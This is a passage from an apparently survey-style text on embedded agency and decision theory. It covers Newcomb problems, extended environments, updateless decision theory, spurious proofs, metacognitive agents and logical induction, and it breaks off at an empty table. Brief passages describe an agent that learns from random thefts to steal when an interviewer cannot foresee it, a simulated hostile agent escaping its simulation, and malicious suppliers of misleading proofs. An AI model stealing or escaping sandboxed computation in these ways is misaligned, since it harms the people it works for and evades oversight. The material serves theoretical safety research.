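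Approximating the oracle doesn't remove the difficulty. The 2016 method often allows several consistent answers, and two engineers who try them in different orders may end up with different oracles. They could agree on an order in advance, but an agent can't count on every other agent it might meet using the same order. The 2025 extension by Wyeth and colleagues still assumes that every program has access to the same oracle.

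## Environments that predict, copy or read the agent: 2009 to 2022

Agents that share a reflective oracle can predict each other because the oracle's answers are consistent with all of their choices at once. Predictors outside the theory don't need an oracle, because an employer interviewing a security guard, or a program reading another program's code, only has to guess better than chance. Even an imperfect guess can determine what situation the agent faces before the agent acts.

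### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

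If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers get $990,000 on average and two-boxers get $11,000. But the contents of the boxes are already fixed when the agent chooses, and whatever they are, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. Philosophers disagree about which argument is right. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a 2009 survey with 931 responses in which 31.4% favored two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

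With these prizes, the predictor only needs to be more than 50.05% accurate for one-boxers to win more on average. Everitt and colleagues therefore think that problems with this structure are fairly common, for example when employers judge whether a job applicant is trustworthy. A predictor that can read an AI's source code could be much more accurate than an employer.

The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with a copy. Two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, and each must cooperate or defect. For example, each might get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting then earns a robot 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other robot does. But the robots will do the same thing, so they can only get 2 each or 1 each. Demski and Garrabrant point out that whether a robot controls one choice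 or both depends on where it draws the boundary around itself.

### Functions of the history and functions of the policy

An ordinary environment gives the probability of the next percept as a function of the history. Such an environment can represent a single round of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, because the payoff depends only on the action. One-boxing always pays $1 million and two-boxing always pays $1,000. An environment that filled the box after the choice would give the same payoffs.

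The formalism fails when the agent sees something that depends on a choice it hasn't made yet. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if the agent would take it alone on seeing it full. Agent F would do that, and agent G would take both. Before they act, both agents have empty histories, yet F sees a million dollars and G sees the large box empty. No function of the history can produce both observations, since it would have to return different outputs for the same input.

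Adding meta-actions to the history, so that it records every computation the agent has run, doesn't help. F and G still see different boxes even if they have run the same computations so far, or none. The record contains what an agent has computed, but the predictor responds to what the agent would do with an input it hasn't received. An agent could simulate itself in front of a full box and add the result to the record, but the predictor would decide whether to fill the box even if the agent never ran that simulation. Recording computations was enough in the Heating Up game because the box there responded to heat from computations that had actually run.

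Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, define the larger class that these cases need. An extended environment takes the agent's whole policy π as an input, as well as the history of percepts *x* and actions *y*:

$$\mu(\pi,\;x_1y_1\ldots x_ny_n)=x_{n+1}.$$

An extended environment takes the agent π as an input, so it can run a copy of the agent on any history, including one that never occurred, and base the next percept on the result. Every ordinary environment is an extended environment that ignores π.

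### The Precommitment game

Some environments depend on the agent's code as well as its policy. The Precommitment game takes place in a simulated grid world called Botworld, where each robot's computer stores its program and data in numbered registers. A robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1, and another called Omega carries cargo worth $100. The game lasts five steps, and Rob scores the value of what he brings home. Omega will trade its cargo for Rob's, but only if Rob has visibly committed himself to the trade.

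Omega lacks the resources to simulate Rob, so it inspects his first eight registers. They must contain a short program that will drop the cargo on the next turn and do nothing else. The other registers may contain anything, including Rob's usual program, which can resume afterwards.

AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, can't win this game from inside Rob because it controls only the output register. It can issue the command to drop the cargo, but its own program stays in the registers that Omega inspects, so Omega refuses to trade. Playing the game forever wouldn't help, and neither would replacing AIXItl with AIXI. A tiny program written for this one game wins easily. An AIXItl outside Botworld could also write a winning program for Rob, which again suggests that it may be enough for the designer to represent the agent's situation.

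However, this game is easier to repair than the one with transparent boxes. Suppose Rob's program has extra commands that write to its own registers. Those commands enter the history, and Omega's response is an ordinary function of them, so Rob could learn that a certain pattern of commands brings $100. Choosing which program to run next is a meta-action. One wrong command could still erase Rob's usual program for good, which is the anvil problem again. The game's designers thought that a version of AIXItl with access to its registers might learn to win, but didn't know how to build one or whether it was possible.

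### Learning from repeated play

An ordinary agent can often treat a predictor as just another part of the environment and learn how it behaves. For example, if an agent plays Newcomb's problem with opaque boxes many times against a perfect predictor, it will find that taking one box pays $1 million and taking both pays $1,000. It will learn to take one box even if it has no model of itself.

The outcome changes if the predictor knows the agent's habits but can't foresee its experiments. Suppose the agent usually does what has paid best, but tries the other option at random in 5% of rounds, and the predictor always predicts the usual choice. While the agent usually takes one box, it gets $1,000,000 each time, but experiments with two boxes bring $1,001,000, so it switches to two boxes. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, so two boxes bring $1,000 and an experiment with one box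 brings nothing. The agent therefore keeps taking two boxes and earns almost $1 million less per round than before, even though it learned from accurate data.

A better learner could look for longer patterns and might adopt the hypothesis that the opaque box is full whenever the learner has taken one box in most of the recent rounds. AIXI's hypotheses include this one because it is a function of the history. The agent in effect learns that it has a reputation, which in most rounds works as well as knowing about the predictor.

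The two hypotheses lead to different predictions in a final round that the agent knows to be final. Under the reputation hypothesis, the box will be full because of the agent's record, and taking both boxes can't hurt the agent later, so it plans to take both. The real predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, and the agent has no later round in which to use what it learned.

Reputation also requires a record of the relevant behavior. Alexander and colleagues imagine an obstacle course with no button, in which spikes appear whenever the agent *would* step on a button if there were one. An agent might guess the pattern from its past behavior around buttons, but not if it has never seen one. Repeated play is therefore a good answer when the predicted situation comes up often and the prediction follows the agent's record, but not when the situation arises once or never.

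### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), puts the agent into the model as a program that the world runs. The agent has its source code *S* and a string *X* containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output *Y*. The Alignment Forum article *Updateless Decision Theory* contrasts UDT with the usual approach, in which nothing in the world model causes the agent's decision.

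A second program describes the world, and it calls *S* wherever the world depends on what the agent does. For Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, it could look like this:

```
def world():
    prediction = S("two boxes in front of you")
    million = 1000000 if prediction == "one" else 0
    choice = S("two boxes in front of you")
    return million if choice == "one" else million + 1000
```

The world program calls *S* twice, once in the predictor and once in the agent's body. Both calls have the same input, so they return the same output. The world returns 1,000,000 if that output is "one" and 1,000 if it is "two", so the agent chooses "one". A world program for the twin prisoner's dilemma would also call *S* twice, and the agent would cooperate.

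In a later version of the theory, the agent chooses a whole policy before it considers what it has seen. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this as

$$EU(f)=\sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E),\qquad f^*=\arg\max_f EU(f).$$

Here *f* is a possible mapping from inputs to outputs, *M(f,E)* is the probability that the world unfolds as *E* if the agent implements *f*, and *U(E)* is the utility of *E*. When the agent receives input *X*, it returns *f\*(X)*.

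With transparent boxes, an agent whose policy is to take only one box when it sees the million earns $1 million, and agents with other policies earn at most $1,000. The UDT agent therefore forgoes the other box's $1,000 even though it can see that the million is there. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers this irrational. He accepts that almost all one-boxers end up richer, but argues that an agent that can see both boxes is guaranteed $1,000 more if it takes both. The disagreement is about whether to judge the act, given the situation the agent is in, or the policy, which helps to determine that situation.

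Choosing a policy in advance also lets an agent keep secrets. In a game from Demski and Garrabrant, Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability *p* that the card is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars. Showing a low card saves her money. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 0.5 and she loses only 25 cents. UDT recommends never showing the card, even when it is low.

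UDT has two serious limits. First, the agent must foresee every situation when it chooses its policy, but an agent smaller than its world will keep thinking of new possibilities. Second, someone has to write the world program with *S* in the right places. The physical world has no labels showing where *S* runs, and a predictor that uses a rough model of the agent doesn't run *S* at all. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent's control over a model of itself should weaken as the model becomes less accurate, but nobody has said exactly how.

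### The five-and-ten problem

A UDT agent must work out what the world program would return for each of its own possible outputs. Proof seems a natural way to do this, but it can fail even when no predictor is present. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent *A* and the universe *U* roughly as follows:

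```
A():
1   search for a proof of a sentence of the form
      "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
2   if the search finds one with x > y, return 5
3   otherwise, return 10

U():
4   if A() = 10, return 10
5   if A() = 5, return 5
```

*A* and *U* can refer to each other's code by the same method that lets a program describe itself. If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5. One would expect the agent to reach line 3 and take the $10, because the search should find only that 5 leads to 5 and 10 leads to 10.

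Let *P* be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". Its second half looks false, since line 4 returns 10. Suppose *P* has a proof.

1. The search in line 1 finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, line 2 returns 5.
2. Line 5 then makes *U* return 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. The agent has not returned 10, so "A() = 10" is false. In logic, an "if" sentence whose condition is false is true whatever follows, so the second half of *P* is also true.
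4. Therefore, if *P* has a proof, *P* is true.

This argument refers only to the two programs, so the proof system can carry it out itself. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove *P*, as supposed, so the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Its reasoning contains no logical error. It turns down the $10 because it expects to get nothing from it, and that expectation follows from its not taking the $10.

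Line 2 treats the two bills differently, but removing that asymmetry doesn't reliably fix the problem. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that instead searches for any proof of what each action leads to, shortest first, and takes the better action. It gets the $10 here because the honest proof is very short. But if someone rewrites *U* to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the honest proof gets longer while the misleading one stays short, so the agent may find the misleading one first.

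The agent can also get a misleading proof from someone else. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev describes an agent that receives a proof, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious supplier can give the agent a valid proof that leads it to take the worse action, so checking proofs more carefully would not protect it.

Adding a little uncertainty often fails too. If the agent is 95% sure that it faces this problem, the same argument can still apply to the case where it does. Uncertainty about hardware can cause another mistake. Suppose an agent believes it always goes left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It will expect going right to be a disaster, because it would go right only if it were damaged. It therefore always goes left, even if the path on the right is better.

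### Repairs and their costs

One repair is called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action at once. A sound proof system can't contain such a proof, since taking the action would make the conclusion false. This blocks the argument in the five-and-ten problem. *P* implies that taking the $10 would bring 0, and line 4 implies that it would bring 10, so together they imply that the agent won't take it. A proof of *P* would therefore lead to a proof that the agent won't take the $10, and the agent would then take it.

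Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* showed that for one class of simple agents, which know the order in which they search for proofs, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee optimal behavior. Playing chicken requires an extra search and deliberately keeps the agent from being certain of its own choice. It can also fail when the environment depends on what is provable. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that action 1 pays $10 unless there is a proof that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays nothing, and that action 2 pays $5. One version of UDT takes action 2, because it can model itself taking action 1 only as a result of the chicken rule, which would mean that the proof existed and action 1 paid nothing. No such proof exists, so action 1 would have paid $10.

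Forced exploration is the other main repair. The agent takes each action with some small probability, at moments it can't predict, and learns from the results. An agent that sometimes takes the $5 and sometimes the $10 will soon find out which is worth more. The direct cost is small here, because an agent that takes the wrong bill 1% of the time loses an average of 5 cents per choice.

The bigger problem is that exploration shows what happens when an agent acts unexpectedly, as in the repeated Newcomb's problem with random experiments. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's code. The interviewer would reject an applicant with a policy of stealing, but a rare, random theft may go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or regards it as a one-off. An agent that learns from its random thefts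 will therefore conclude that stealing is worthwhile.

Another proposal is to compare copies of the agent that each have one action built in. No copy reasons about its own choice, so the circular argument doesn't arise. This works for the five-and-ten problem, but an opponent that reads code can tell a copy with a built-in action from the original and may treat it differently. The proposal therefore needs the added assumption that other agents ignore this difference.

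### Actions as evidence about the world

Everitt and colleagues approached the problem through probability, giving the environment a hidden state *s* that contains facts about the agent that the agent can't see. The agent's model includes the probability of each of its own actions given *s*, so the agent predicts its actions as well as its percepts, and its actions can be evidence about *s*. They required every action to have a positive probability to avoid dividing by zero.

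The two main theories of rational choice differ in how they use this evidence. Evidential decision theory calculates the probability of a percept *e* given an action *a* as

$$P(e\mid a)=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a).$$

Causal decision theory calculates it as

$$P(e\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s).$$

The only difference is the last term. An evidential agent updates its beliefs about the hidden state on the action it is considering, while a causal agent does not, because the action can't cause the state. In Newcomb's problem, *s* is the content of the opaque box, so the evidential agent takes one box and the causal agent takes both.

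The evidential agent does worse in the toxoplasmosis problem, in which a parasite makes people want to pet cats. Suppose half of all people have the parasite, and 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people would pet a kitten that can't infect them. Petting is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10. The evidential agent puts the chance of infection at 80% if it pets the kitten and 20% if it doesn't, so it values petting at −7 and not petting at −2, and leaves the kitten alone. The causal agent puts the chance at 50% either way, so it values petting at −4 and not petting at −5, and correctly pets the kitten.

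Earlier work had mostly considered single choices. When Everitt and colleagues extended the theories to sequences of choices, evidential decision theory split in two. An action-evidential agent updates only on its next action, and a policy-evidential agent updates on its whole plan. They programmed all three agents and ran them on five problems:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
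|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one box | one box | both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | doesn't sign, one box | doesn't sign, one box | signs, one box |
| Newcomb with a chance to look | doesn't look, one box | doesn't look, one box | indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Toxoplasmosis | doesn't pet | doesn't pet | pets |
| Toxoplasmosis with a doctor | sees doctor, doesn't pet | no doctor, doesn't pet | sees doctor, pets |

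The contract costs $300,000 and obliges the agent to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction, because it knows that it would otherwise take both boxes. Like Rob, it has to bind its future self to trade with a predictor. The evidential agents' weakness is that they refuse to look inside the opaque box, because they would take both boxes once they knew what was in it. In the last problem, the policy-evidential agent treats its plan not to pet kittens as evidence that it is healthy, so it skips a doctor who could cure it.

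Everitt and colleagues judged the agents by the utility they get, and concluded that neither theory is the final answer. They also acknowledged that none of these agents models the environment as containing itself. If an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own source code, the two choices are connected logically rather than causally, and their causal graphs do not represent that connection. Even the causal agent's choices depend on which uncertainties the modeler assigns to the hidden state, and the researchers knew of no general rule for assigning them.

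### Testing agents in extended environments

Alexander and colleagues turned policy-dependent environments into a practical test. They argued that an agent can do well on average across many extended environments only if it considers its own hypothetical behavior, because otherwise the environments' responses will often look random to it. They released a library of 25 such environments. To make them run quickly, they let each environment create untrained copies of the agent and train them on whatever history it needs.

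In one of these environments, Tempting Button, the agent enters a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. In a room with a button, the agent gets +1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it. In a room without one, the environment simulates what the agent would do if there were a button, and gives the agent −1 if the simulated agent pushes it and +1 if it doesn't. Always pushing earns −0.5 per room on average, and never pushing earns +0.5.

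Four standard learning agents did badly over 100,000 steps. A Q-learner, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, averaged −0.449. Three agents based on neural networks, DQN, A2C and PPO, averaged −0.467, −0.498 and −0.242. These results are evidence against the claim that ordinary agents will learn such patterns from repeated play. They are weaker evidence that the agents needed self-representation, because these agents choose according to what they currently observe. An agent with a longer memory might learn that empty rooms give higher rewards after it has left several buttons alone.

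Alexander and colleagues also tested a transformation they call the reality check. The transformed agent checks whether every action in its history is one it would have taken. If so, it acts as the original agent would, and if not, it repeats its first action forever. They ran each agent, with and without the check, on all 25 environments and on versions with the rewards reversed, using five random seeds. An agent that ignores its environment scores 0.

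| Agent | Original | With reality check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Simple | 0.757 | 0.715 |
| Q-learner | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 |
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 |

The check improved all four standard agents, probably by making the environments easier to predict rather than by teaching the agents about themselves. Alexander and colleagues proved that the transformed agent acts exactly as the original would on any history it actually produces. The check changes only what a simulated copy does in histories that could never happen, where the copy always acts the same way. For example, one environment rewards the agent for acting as it would have acted if all its past rewards had been zero. With the check, this environment just rewards one fixed action, which an ordinary Q-learner can easily learn to take.

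The check resembles hardened AIXI, which also recalculates its past choices. But the check would be dangerous in the irradiated room, because a single corrupted action would fail it and the robot would repeat its first action from then on.

Simple, an agent with no model of itself, scored highest. It takes the first action that has never brought a punishment after the current observation. Alexander and colleagues attributed its success to the library's lack of sophistication. They also cautioned against ranking the standard agents by these scores, because they had tested only one configuration of each. A high score therefore shows that an agent's behavior suits these environments, but not that the agent represents itself, just as a program with no self-representation can do well on Newcomb's problem by always taking one box.

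Their argument is more convincing for an agent that faces many unfamiliar predictors, because no fixed habit suits them all, but 25 simple environments can't test that. They planned harder environments, such as an Atari game with two joysticks that do the same thing. In that game, the agent loses points for using a different joystick from the one it would have used if all its rewards had been zero.

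## Learning agents that can run programs: 2019 to 2026

The environments that Alexander and colleagues built could run copies of the agent, but the agents couldn't run anything themselves, so an agent in an empty room couldn't simulate what it would do with a button. In 2019, Vanessa Kosoy began to describe learning agents that run programs of their own choosing and learn from the outputs. She called this Turing reinforcement learning, because it connects a reinforcement learner to a universal Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) renamed the agents metacognitive agents, because "reinforcement learning" suggests that the agent can recover from any mistake, and she wanted a theory for worlds where it can't.

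### The internal interface

A metacognitive agent has an external interface, through which it acts on the world and observes it, and an internal one, through which it runs programs and sees their outputs. Kosoy splits the sets of actions and observations accordingly:

$$A=A_0\times A_1,\qquad O=O_0\times O_1.$$

On each turn the agent chooses an external action from $A_0$ and an internal action from $A_1$, and it receives an observation of each type. For example, a chess program might make no move on the board while it simulates a knight capture. In Kosoy's terms, the "core" is the part of the agent that learns and chooses, and the "envelope" is the part that runs the programs.

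Running a program is a meta-action, as it was for Russell and Wefald. In a metalevel decision process, the designer has to supply the probability of each result. A metacognitive agent instead starts out unsure what programs will output and learns from experience, much as it learns about the weather.

Let Γ be the set of all the ways one could assign outputs to programs. Only one of these assignments is correct. The others are mathematically impossible, such as one in which a program that adds 2 and 2 prints 5, but the agent has to consider many of them because it can't compute every output. A hypothesis then has the form

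$$\Lambda:\Pi\to\square\big(\Gamma\times(A\times O)^\omega\big).$$

Here Π is the set of policies, and $(A\times O)^\omega$ is the set of infinite histories of actions and observations. Λ maps each policy to a set of probability distributions over pairs of an output assignment and a history. The set can contain more than one distribution because a hypothesis may leave some probabilities open, in which case the agent judges a policy by its worst case.

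Putting the outputs and the history in one distribution lets the agent connect them. Suppose the agent believes that tomorrow's tide will be as high as the number that program *P* prints. It can run *P* to predict the tide, or wait and measure the tide to learn what *P* prints.

### A slow program and a fast one

Kosoy used an example to show how an agent can learn by thinking before it meets a situation. Suppose the world follows a short program $P_1$ that takes a long time to run (hypothesis $H_1$). A much longer program $P_2$ computes the same function quickly, so the hypothesis that the world follows $P_2$ ($H_2$) is also true. An agent that favors short hypotheses will learn $H_1$ from a few observations, but each prediction will arrive too late to be of much use. $H_2$ would give the agent predictions in time, but learning it from the world alone would take a great many observations.

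The agent can use its spare time to learn a third hypothesis, *M*, that $H_1$ and $H_2$ are equivalent. It then has the speed of $P_2$ without the observations $H_2$ would normally require.

Suppose an agent controls the gates of a dam (the numbers here are invented). It learns about the river only during storms, and each storm rules out half of the remaining hypotheses. $P_1$ is 20 bits long, so the agent needs about 20 storms to identify it. $P_2$ is 200 bits long and would take about 200 storms. After heavy rain the flood reaches the dam in two hours, but $P_1$ takes six hours to predict its height, while $P_2$ takes one second.

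In dry weather, the agent can run $P_1$ on imaginary storms four times a day and compare the results with those of fast programs such as $P_2$. If each comparison also rules out half of the remaining candidates, the agent needs about 200 comparisons, or 50 days. It can therefore predict floods in time after 20 storms and 50 days of spare computation, instead of after 200 storms.

The agent learns from examples that the two programs agree, without proving it, so it can start using $P_2$ while a Gödel machine would still be looking for a proof. But the agent may be wrong about a storm unlike any it has tried.

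Kosoy wanted to generalize this example into a guarantee. An agent should be able to exploit a mathematical hypothesis together with a physical one if it has enough computational experience for the complexity of the first and enough physical experience for the complexity of the second. For the dam, that means about 200 comparisons and 20 storms.

This gives the agent no direct way to learn about programs that take too long to run. If $P_1$ took a century, the agent could never compare it with anything. This could be a reason to give the agent logic, so that it can prove theorems about such programs, but Kosoy doubted that doing so would lead to anything practical that a simpler learner without logic couldn't do. Abram Demski answered that logic might be useful there, but that his own argument for logic was different.

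### Describing a world too big to run

The internal interface also helps with the problem of Soares's bounded inductor, which assigns probability zero to the world that runs it. Unlike the inductor, a metacognitive agent can have a hypothesis that mentions a program without running the program.

Kosoy suggests going further and putting all of the agent's beliefs about the world "inside quotation". For example, the agent could hold the hypothesis that the world is a random draw from Solomonoff's distribution over computable worlds. This distribution is uncomputable, but its definition is short, and anyone who knew the output of every program could sample from it. Much of the agent's uncertainty about the world then becomes uncertainty about computations, which it can reduce by running programs. If the world is computable, the agent can describe it exactly and be uncertain only about what the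 computations in the description would return.

The same is true of a computable world that contains the agent, so an agent can have a true hypothesis about a world too big for it to simulate. That answers Soares's objection about what an agent can represent. But the hypothesis doesn't identify which part of that world is the agent, and the agent can use the hypothesis only as far as it can learn about the computations involved.

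### Ignoring computations or assuming them known

Kosoy considered two ways to turn each hypothesis about computations into an ordinary hypothesis about the world, which would make the new theory unnecessary. She argued that neither gives the right standard for judging an agent. Learning theory usually judges an agent by its regret, which is how much less reward it gets than the best policy for the true hypothesis. Low regret is impressive only if the best policy is good, and achievable only if an agent could learn to match that policy.

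The first way is to ignore computations by deleting Γ and the internal actions and observations from the hypothesis. The remaining hypothesis covers only the external world and what the agent can count on there without running any programs. The second way is to assume that the agent already knows every program's output, by conditioning the hypothesis on the correct member of Γ.

In each round of an invented game, the agent receives a program and can either say whether it prints 0 or 1, or pass. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer, and 0.6 for passing. Half of the programs finish before the agent has to answer, and the other half would run for years.

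If we ignore computations, nothing is known about the answers, and even a coin toss guarantees only 0.5 on average. The best guaranteed policy is to pass every time for 0.6, so an agent can have no regret without ever running a program. If we assume that every output is known, the best policy gets 1 in every round, and no practical agent could come close. Kosoy compares the agent with policies that can use the internal interface. The best of these runs each program, answers if the program finishes in time, and otherwise passes, for an average of (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8.

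A standard that ignores computations is too weak because it doesn't reward the agent for using its computer well. Treating the computations as known makes the standard too strong and, as Kosoy notes, leads back to agents like AIXI. Her own standard is a reasonable compromise, but it is useful only if practical algorithms can meet it for a rich set of hypotheses, which she hasn't shown in general.

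She sees a possible starting point in existing methods for learning finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. In these methods, the learner needs to ask two kinds of question. It can ask what the machine does with a given input, and it can propose a complete description of the machine and ask for an input on which the description fails. For example, if a machine prints 1 when the number of 1s in its input is divisible by three, a learner that has tried only short inputs might guess that it prints 1 only when there are no 1s. The input 111 would show that the guess is wrong. The number of questions needed grows only polynomially with the size of the smallest correct description. A metacognitive agent can answer the first kind of question by running the program. To answer the second, it can predict outputs with its current description until it gets one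 wrong.

### Practising on one's own beliefs

In learning theory, a trap is a mistake that an agent can't undo. Suppose that in one possible world, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 forever and pressing the right button gives 0 forever, and that in another world the rewards are swapped. The agent has to press one of them, and by the time it knows which world it is in, it can't change its reward, so no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret in both worlds.

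An agent can still choose the button that its prior favors. But Kosoy points out that when traps are possible, finding even an approximately best policy for a given prior is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. This holds even with only a few hypotheses, none of which involves chance.

Her sketch of a solution treats the agent's prior as a program. Given any history, this program returns the agent's own probabilities for what it will observe next, so the agent can use it as a simulator. Mistakes made in simulation do no lasting harm, so the agent can explore there freely and look for a simple rule that separates safe actions from dangerous ones. It might find, for example, that nothing irreversible happens if it stays off the roof. It then experiments in the real world only with actions that the rule allows.

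In the simplest version, the agent does all this practice before it acts. In a more realistic version, it practises while acting, starting each simulation from its current situation. Kosoy calls the resulting guarantee opportunistic, because the agent benefits if at any point its beliefs happen to allow a useful rule.

Running programs could help an agent with the anvil problem. If its prior includes worlds in which it earns no more reward once its computer is crushed, it can discover the danger in simulation. But if the anvil is harmless in every world it considers likely, it will practise dropping anvils in simulation and conclude that they are safe, because running programs helps it work out what its beliefs imply but doesn't add possibilities they leave out.

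An agent can also use what it learns about computations to learn better. Suppose a program *b* prints a rule for guessing the outputs of other programs. Kosoy's theory includes the hypothesis that the belief this rule expresses is true, whatever it turns out to be. This is circular, because the belief may concern *b*'s own output. She used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that the hypothesis always has a consistent interpretation. An agent that can learn such hypotheses can adopt the belief as its new starting point and learn faster from then on.

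Kosoy presents this as a formal version of recursive self-improvement. Unlike the Gödel machine, it requires no proof that the new starting point is better, but it also changes less. The agent improves its beliefs about computations but has no description of the processor or of the code in the core.

### Logical induction

The best-known rival approach to logical uncertainty is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016. It assigns a probability to every sentence in a mathematical language and revises the probabilities as a theorem prover produces proofs. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence turns out to be true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%.

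The traders in this market are efficient programs, and each looks for a pattern that the prices don't reflect. If shares in "program *n* prints an even number" always sold for 50 cents, although 90% of these programs print even numbers, a trader that bought one share for each program would gain 40 cents per share on average, and its profit would grow without limit. Each day, the algorithm examines the strategies of the traders considered so far and sets prices that they can't exploit, and it adds more traders over time. In the long run, no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, so the price of these shares has to approach 90 cents.

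The method can therefore assign sensible probabilities to sentences long before anyone finds a proof. If no efficient program can find a pattern in certain very distant digits of π, the method will eventually give each possible value of those digits a probability of about 10%. It also has to learn about its own probabilities, since some of the sentences are about the algorithm itself.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* makes four criticisms of logical induction. Logical induction guarantees good beliefs, but Kosoy wants a guarantee that the agent will achieve its goals. Its guarantees apply only in the limit, with no useful account of how fast it learns, and it learns from theorems in an order that it doesn't control. In its present form, it doesn't address how much computation it needs. It also doesn't use what it has learned to improve the way it learns.

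The fixed order of theorems is probably the most important limitation for an agent that has to manage its own thinking. The dam's controller could choose to run $P_1$ on imaginary storms, but a logical inductor has to wait for its theorem prover to reach the relevant facts, perhaps after an enormous number of irrelevant ones. It has no meta-actions, so it has no equivalent of the value of computation.

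Logical induction is also more fully worked out. Garrabrant and colleagues gave a complete algorithm and proved that it has the claimed properties, while the work on metacognitive agents consists mostly of definitions, sketches and proposed theorems. In a later comment on her 2023 overview, Kosoy wrote that the framework seemed increasingly important but that an in-depth analysis was "still pending". Her undated funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists the framework among her research group's main subjects. The two approaches may be compatible. Kosoy reported that her colleague Alex Appel had found connections between logical induction and her own theory of learning with partly unspecified probabilities.

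### The assumption that running programs is harmless

An agent can learn about computations by trying them only if it survives the experiments. Kosoy therefore assumes, as an approximation, that running most programs has no irreversible harmful side effects, even though many actions in the outside world may. An agent that survives long enough can then learn most facts about computations and use them to act more carefully in the outside world.

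This is reasonable for ordinary programs on an ordinary computer, since a task like sorting a list doesn't usually damage anything. But even a small fraction of harmful programs could be a serious problem. If one program in a million did lasting harm, an agent that ran a thousand randomly chosen programs a second would reach a harmful one after about 17 minutes on average. A real agent would choose programs that looked useful, which might make the risk lower or higher.

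Kosoy acknowledges exceptions, such as a program that exploits a flaw in the hardware. She suggests that the agent could guard against this by slightly randomising the code it runs. That might defeat an exploit that needs a precise sequence of instructions, but it wouldn't stop a long search from heating the room. She also warns that an agent that is certain its computations can never have side effects might simulate a hostile agent, which could then find a way to affect the world outside the simulation.

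The assumption sets aside several cases that make embedded agency difficult. In the Heating Up game, running a program has an irreversible side effect, because heat from the search destroys the prizes. Other examples are a computation that overheats the agent's hardware, a program that overwrites the agent's memory, and a spy who can learn the agent's plans from its electricity consumption. The assumption also sets aside one of Demski and Garrabrant's main concerns, that a process inside the agent might work against the agent as a whole.

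The theory may still be able to describe these cases. Because Λ covers the external and internal parts of the history together, a hypothesis could include the rule that running a program raises the reading on a thermometer. If the heat did no permanent damage, the agent could learn this rule by experience, as it could in the repaired version of the Heating Up game. The assumption matters when the damage is permanent, because the agent then can't safely learn by trial and error which programs are dangerous.

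Even without side effects, the core would remain outside the model. A hypothesis can describe a faulty envelope that sometimes returns the wrong output, but it takes the policy as given, so it cannot describe an anvil that lands on the core and changes the policy. Kosoy treats the agent's privileged position as a separate problem, and her infra-Bayesian physicalism builds on metacognitive agents to address it.

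### Learning when to decide

Kosoy's agents are theoretical, but researchers have trained simpler ones to control their computation. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent could learn when computation is worthwhile through ordinary reinforcement learning, without a separate process to supervise it. They started from DQN, a standard learning agent that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action.

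They tested this on Atari video games, which run at 60 frames per second. DQN normally makes a decision every five frames, or 12 times a second, whether or not anything important is happening. The new agent, Compute DQN, chooses both an action and whether to repeat it for 5, 10, 20 or 40 frames. It computes almost nothing until that time is up, but it also can't react to changes on the screen. At the slowest rate, it looks at the screen once every two thirds of a second.

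Each decision reduces the agent's reward by a fixed amount *c*. Orenstein and colleagues set *c* for each game by dividing the total reward of a fully trained DQN by the number of decisions it made. With this value of *c*, DQN itself would have a net score of zero. An agent that got the same reward with half as many decisions would keep half of it.

They trained both agents for 40 million decisions on each of 46 games and averaged the results over ten runs:

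| | DQN | Compute DQN |
|---|---:|---:|
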